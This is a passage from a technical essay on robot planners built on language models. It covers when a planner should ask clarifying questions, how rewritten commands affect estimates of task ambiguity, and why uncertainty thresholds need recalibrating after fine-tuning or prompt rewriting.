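Under the earlier penalties of 20 for a failure and 1 for a question, the unnecessary question in the first row incurs a penalty of 1. Acting on the bare command without asking incurs an average penalty of 4, and the robot would give no sign of uncertainty.

To judge what the person wants, the planner needs the original request with its reasons, earlier turns and any vagueness, but the policy needs a short command in familiar words to carry out the task. The planner should therefore settle the goal from the original request, asking a question if necessary, before software writes the command for that goal. A second check can compare the command with the original request in the actual scene. Task ambiguity u is then estimated from the original request, and the chance of failure f is estimated from the rewritten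 command, which the policy receives.

Li and colleagues' prompt for generating paraphrases forbids resolving any ambiguity, so "the bowl" must stay "the bowl". This rule is right for test and training data, where the paraphrase must match the original. But a command for execution must specify "the plastic bowl" once the planner has good grounds for choosing that bowl.

Watts and Cui's experiments don't test this division of labour, because their rewriter passes its output directly to the policy and they measure success on known tasks. An experiment on ambiguous requests would also have to count the questions the robot should have asked.

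### Why the old threshold no longer applies

The uncertainty threshold at which a planner asks for help is based on the scores one system gave to one set of inputs. Further training changes the scores, and rewriting instructions changes the inputs. For example, base OpenVLA's average disagreement between wordings fell from 0.281 to 0.204 after paraphrase training. This comparison is rough because the episodes were different. Still, a threshold set on the old values would probably be crossed less often, even at the same risk of failure.

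Fine-tuning can make a planner more accurate and still make the old threshold unsafe. Suppose a planner gives the correct option the highest probability in 80% of cases, and in another 10% the correct option comes second but still clears the cutoff. The prediction set then contains the correct option in 90% of cases, so coverage is 90%. After fine-tuning, the planner is right in 85% of cases, but in the other 15% it gives a wrong option nearly all the probability. Coverage drops to 85%, and the robot never asks for help because each prediction set now holds a single option.

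Developers therefore need to recalibrate the whole system. They should collect original requests, label what each person wanted, pass every request through the final rewriter and model, and set the threshold from the resulting scores. If calibration and household requests are exchangeable, they stay exchangeable when the same fixed rewriter processes both. Developers can't calibrate on requests they used to develop the rules or train the policy, because the system will tend to do unusually well on them.

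A change in how the robot responds to its own uncertainty can have the same effect. Li and colleagues used other tasks from the same suite to set a threshold meant to flag 10% of planning steps. The threshold flagged 15.6% of steps on ordinary runs and 33.3% when the robot planned more often whenever its proposals disagreed, because the robot then made more of its plans in situations that raise the score.
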